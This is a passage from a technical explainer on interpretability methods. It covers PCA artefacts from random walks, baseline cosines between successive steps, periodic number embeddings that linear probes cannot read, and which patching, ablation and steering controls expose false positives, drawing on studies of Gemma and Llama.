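Prompts can be misaligned in this way, although a transformer's coordinates can't, because they all come from the same run. If "Latvia" takes two tokens in one prompt and the country in its place in another prompt takes one, every later token is shifted by one position. A researcher who records one quantity along many such prompts and applies PCA to the curves will find the derivative of $z$ as the first component, because subtracting the average curve removes most of $z$ itself. Aligning the prompts by word or separator instead of token number avoids the problem.

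### Why a random walk looks like a wave

Each step of a random walk is independent of the steps before it. Even so, when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, PCA turns the walk into a series of clean cosines. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives this roughly as follows.

1. Put the $n$ positions in the rows of a matrix $X$ and the steps in the rows of $R$. Then $SX = R$, where $S$ subtracts from each position the one before it.
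2. Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If their average squared length is one, $RR^\top$ is close to the identity matrix, so the dot products between positions are $XX^\top \approx (S^\top S)^{-1}$.
3. Apart from one corner, $S^\top S$ has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it. Away from the ends, this is the graph Laplacian of a chain that joins each position to the next. For long walks its harmonics are cosines, $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, with eigenvalues $2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)$.
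4. The dot products involve the inverse of this matrix, so the slowest harmonic gets the most variance. Component $k$ has

$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{2 - 2\cos(\pi k/n)} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of component $k$ in the total is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first two together explain 76%, which would normally look like strong evidence of a simple underlying structure.

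Along the walk, the first component traces half a cosine wave and the second a full one. Because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting one against the other gives a parabola, and the walk appears to turn back halfway. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and it matched these curves very closely. The result doesn't depend on how the steps are distributed, provided they average zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps. Adding momentum, so that each step partly continues the previous one, doesn't change each component's share of the variance for long walks. With a constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before.

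The residual stream is a running sum, so its path across layers can be compared with a random walk. A forum post, *The purposeful drunkard*, argues that if activations behave like a random walk from layer to layer, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data. A 32-layer model gives 33 vectors per token, and in a high-dimensional random walk with 33 positions, the first two principal components explain about 61% and 15% of the variance. Real updates tend to grow with depth, though, so a fair comparison needs random steps with the same lengths as the real ones.

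Testing on new prompts can also help. PCA picks the directions along which one random walk looks like cosines, and an independent walk won't show the same cosines along them. If directions found on one set of prompts show the same wave on another set, the prompts at least share a path, though it may be only a smooth curve, like the positional spiral that Song and Zhong found in every text.

### When successive steps seem to alternate

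A path can also seem to swing back and forth when its points are unrelated. Let $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent random vectors with the same mean and a total variance of $V$. The two steps between them are $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_2 - x_1$. They share only $x_1$, which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so their expected dot product is $-V$. Each step has an expected squared length of $2V$. In many dimensions both quantities stay close to their averages, and the cosine between the steps is therefore close to

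$$\frac{-V}{2V} = -0.5$$

or an angle of 120°. An unusually large $x_1$ means a large step out and a large step back. In one dimension the cosine is always 1 or −1, and it averages −1/3, because the middle one of three independent values is the highest or lowest two times out of three.

To get the values for related points, let each deviation from the mean be a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analyse PCA for this process too. It turns into a random walk as $\varphi$ approaches 1, gives independent points at 0, and overshoots the mean when $\varphi$ is negative. They don't calculate the cosine between steps, but it follows from the correlations. Points $m$ positions apart have a correlation of $\varphi^m$, so once the process has settled down the cosine is about

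$$\frac{-V(1-\varphi)^2}{2V(1-\varphi)} = -\frac{1-\varphi}{2}$$

The same calculation for steps two apart gives $-\varphi(1-\varphi)/2$.

| Path | $\varphi$ | Cosine of successive steps | Cosine of steps two apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | near 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakly related points | 0.2 | −0.40 | −0.08 |
| Independent points | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Overshooting points | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.38 |

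Anderson reported that steps along generated text alternate in direction, with a cosine of about −0.4 between consecutive steps. This value is consistent with a correlation of 0.16 to 0.20 between neighbouring points. Noise around a slowly drifting path could also produce it. Back-and-forth movement beyond chance would give a cosine below −0.5, the value expected by chance.

The curvature measure from the work on straightening needs the same baseline. Curvature is about 120° for a sequence of unrelated vectors and about 90° for a random walk. A fall from 120° towards 90° may therefore mean only that neighbouring vectors have become more alike, not that the path tends to keep going in one direction.

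### A peak in the spectrum without usable structure

Number codes differ because the waves run over the numbers themselves, and some are too fast to be artefacts of the analysis. But a real wave may still be useless to the model. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 vary with each possible period as the number increases.

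Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every pretrained system tested, including GPT-2, Llama, DeepSeek-V3, several non-transformer language models, and word embeddings that predate transformers. They appeared even when the researchers replaced each embedding with its token's frequency in the training text.

Fu and colleagues then trained three kinds of model, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. They tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division by 2 or 10. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result:

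| Source of the number vectors | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network | yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | yes | chance | chance |
| Frequency in the text | yes | chance | chance |

The LSTM's period-10 signal was actually stronger than the transformer's. To see how a strong signal can be unreadable, write each number as $n = 2m + r$, where $r$ is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and give it the one-dimensional embedding $r + Bm$. This is a simple case of a construction in their proof. With $B = 0.001$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.5 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.5, so one threshold separates them. With $B = 10$, the numbers land at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and so on, and no threshold does much better than guessing. The strength of the period-2 wave depends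 only on the difference between the average even and average odd embedding,

$$\frac{N}{4}\left(\mu_{\text{odd}} - \mu_{\text{even}}\right)^2$$

where $N$ is how many numbers there are. If each odd number is compared with the even number just before it, this difference is 1 for both values of $B$, and the wave is equally strong.

The general theorem shows that no linear probe can beat chance if the signal at a period and its harmonics is zero. It also shows that for any signal strength, there are embeddings with that strength on which every linear probe performs arbitrarily close to chance. Probe accuracy depends on the spread between the groups relative to the spread within them, along the same directions. In the LSTM, the periodic signal lay along directions in which numbers with the same last digit differed widely.

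The peaks seem to come from how often each number occurs. When the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, a transformer still developed the peaks, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Learning a code the probe could read depended on more than frequency, such as numbers appearing alongside relevant text and other numbers. It also depended on the architecture, since adding residual connections to the LSTM enabled it to learn such a code.

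### When the visible circle does not control the answer

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., preprint, October 2026) compares the periodic directions for numbers with the directions that control a model's answers. The prompts are plain sums and subtractions without demonstrations, so the experiment concerns a code learned in pretraining, which represents the result using periodic functions of its size. The main model is Gemma 4 12B, with Llama-3.1-8B for comparison.

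They found the controlling directions by distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that learns which part of the vector to replace:

1. Choose two prompts with different answers, such as 31 and 52, and record the vectors $h_b$ (base) and $h_d$ (donor) at the last position of the prompt.
2. Choose a small number of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, and copy only the donor's coordinates along them:

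$$h_b' = h_b + R\left(R^\top h_d - R^\top h_b\right)$$

3. Run the remaining layers and measure the probability of the donor's answer. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust $R$ by gradient descent to raise that probability over thousands of pairs.
4. Test the result on sums that the search did not use, counting a success only if the model writes the donor's whole answer.

In Gemma, 22 of the 3,840 dimensions at layer 43 were enough for success rates of 69% to 86%, depending on the operation and on whether the sum came as text or as an image. Juan and colleagues then ordered the learned directions by how closely they matched the periodic ones, and copied only some of them:

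| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 16 | 22 |
| Effect from the 11 closest to the periodic code | about 84% | about 23% |
| Effect from the remaining directions alone | little | about 7% |
| Average squared cosine between those 11 and the periodic code | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Steering along the periodic code makes the intended number the top answer | 52% | about 5%, near chance |

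Gemma has a visible code for the last digit, a circle that appears at layer 35 and is clear by layer 38. The researchers therefore call this periodic geometry a signature of the number and argue that Gemma's answer doesn't depend on it. In Llama, the periodic geometry is much closer to what the answer depends on, which agrees with the interventions by Feucht and colleagues.

The contrast is probably less sharp than the figures of 84% and 23% suggest. Eleven directions make up over two thirds of Llama's set but only half of Gemma's. The score also counts only fully correct answers, so a partial change can move the model towards the right answer and still fail. In Gemma, the two halves recovered 23% and 7% of the effect separately but all of it together, so neither figure measures how much that half contributes. Even in Llama, the 11 directions only partly overlap with the periodic code, since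 a squared cosine of 13.1% corresponds to an angle of about 69°.

#### Effects that arrive one token later

Some of Gemma's number information has almost no effect on the next token. The researchers divided the 22 directions into 9 that line up with the output vectors for the ten digits and 13 that the output layer can't read. Copying only those 13 produced the donor's answer in 3% to 6% of cases, which might suggest that the model doesn't use them.

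But Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. When the researchers took the 9 directions from a prompt with the answer 52 and the 13 hidden directions from one with the answer 57, the model usually wrote 5 and then 7. Over many such pairs, it produced the number from the 13 directions 69% of the time, compared with 9% when those directions came from an unrelated number. Measuring only the next token would have missed the effect of the 13 directions. Tests of a graph-shaped layout that score only the next word could miss similar effects.

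#### Similar geometry in different directions

Transfer between tasks may also fail because the tasks represent the same information in different directions. Directions learned from text sums recovered an average of 53% of the effect when the same sums came as images, and vice versa. Rotating and rescaling the changes before inserting them raised the average to 91%, while rescaling alone recovered less than 1%.

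So the two formats arrange numbers in the same way but along different directions. This affects the test of whether add-$k$ prompts and calendar questions share a calculation. If copying the offset from one to the other had no effect, the two tasks might still represent it with the same geometry, but rotated.

### What each method can establish

The methods fail in different ways, so each needs its own control. The table includes sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each residual-stream vector from a few directions in a large learned list. Researchers then label a direction by looking at the texts in which it is active.

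| Method | What it can establish | Typical false positive | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Where the chosen vectors vary most | A wave or arch from any smooth path | Random walks with matched steps |
| Probe | The vectors contain the information in a readable form | The probe memorises its data, or reads what any network would pass on | Held-out prompts and an untrained model |
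| Sparse autoencoder | A few directions at a time can rebuild the vectors | A convincing label for a direction that only marks certain tokens | An untrained model and new texts |
| Ablation | The output depends on what the experimenter removed | General damage to the vector | Removing an equally large part along other directions |
| Patching | The inserted activation carries enough to change the output | Other information comes along, such as an answer the model has already copied | A donor that differs only in the quantity under test |
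| Steering | A direction can push the output in a predicted way | Any large push would have a similar effect | Other vectors of the same length |

#### Shuffled order and matched walks

Shuffling the recorded vectors along the text or across layers tests only whether their order matters. A random walk would also pass this test, because shuffling destroys its smooth arch, so a difference between the real and shuffled order is not evidence of an oscillation.

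A better comparison is a smooth process with no rhythm. *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually* (Re, Tosato et al., 2022) describes the AR(1) process, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random step. Its spectrum, averaged over many runs, falls steadily with frequency, but a single run can have peaks by chance. An experimenter could fit the fraction and the step size to the real series, simulate a thousand series of the same length, and check whether the real peak is higher than the highest peak in nearly every simulated series.

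A random walk simulated for comparison with a whole path of vectors should have steps that match the real ones in length and in how their variance is spread over directions. This simulation still applies if the real steps occupy only a few dozen dimensions, where the formula for high-dimensional walks no longer holds.

#### Untrained models

An untrained model, with the same architecture but random weights, shows how much of a pattern comes from the input and the architecture's basic operations. Arditi's toy model of neighbour mixing serves as this control for the graph layouts, since it produces a grid from random vectors without any training. The control is especially useful for sparse autoencoders and probes, because layers with random weights still preserve information about the input token. A direction that is active at every comma may look like a learned concept even though any network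 would contain it.

Sparse autoencoders can also make periodic codes harder to find. A circle is continuous, but an autoencoder that may use only a few directions at a time can represent it with many separate directions, each active for a small range of angles. A researcher who inspects these directions one by one could miss the circle.

#### Random directions and shuffled labels

Controls can also be too easy to beat. Juan and colleagues tested whether the 13 hidden directions identify numbers across formats and operations. They aligned the representations and then matched numbers that the alignment had not used. With 20 candidates, the right number came first 75.5% of the time, versus 5.2% with shuffled labels, which is about chance. But 13 random directions that the output layer couldn't read reached 38.3%, so a comparison with shuffled labels alone would have made even random directions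 look meaningful.

Random directions in the full residual stream are also too easy a baseline to beat, as in Ransome's removal of the grid's directions. When Juan and colleagues tested how well directions transfer between conditions, they avoided this problem by drawing their random subspaces from the main directions along which the model's vectors vary.

Their removal experiment shows how much such a comparison can matter. For sums presented as images, copying the learned directions succeeded 75% of the time. Removing the nine directions that distinguish the digits cut this to 0.5%, but removing nine random directions cut it to 34%, a loss of more than half the original effect.
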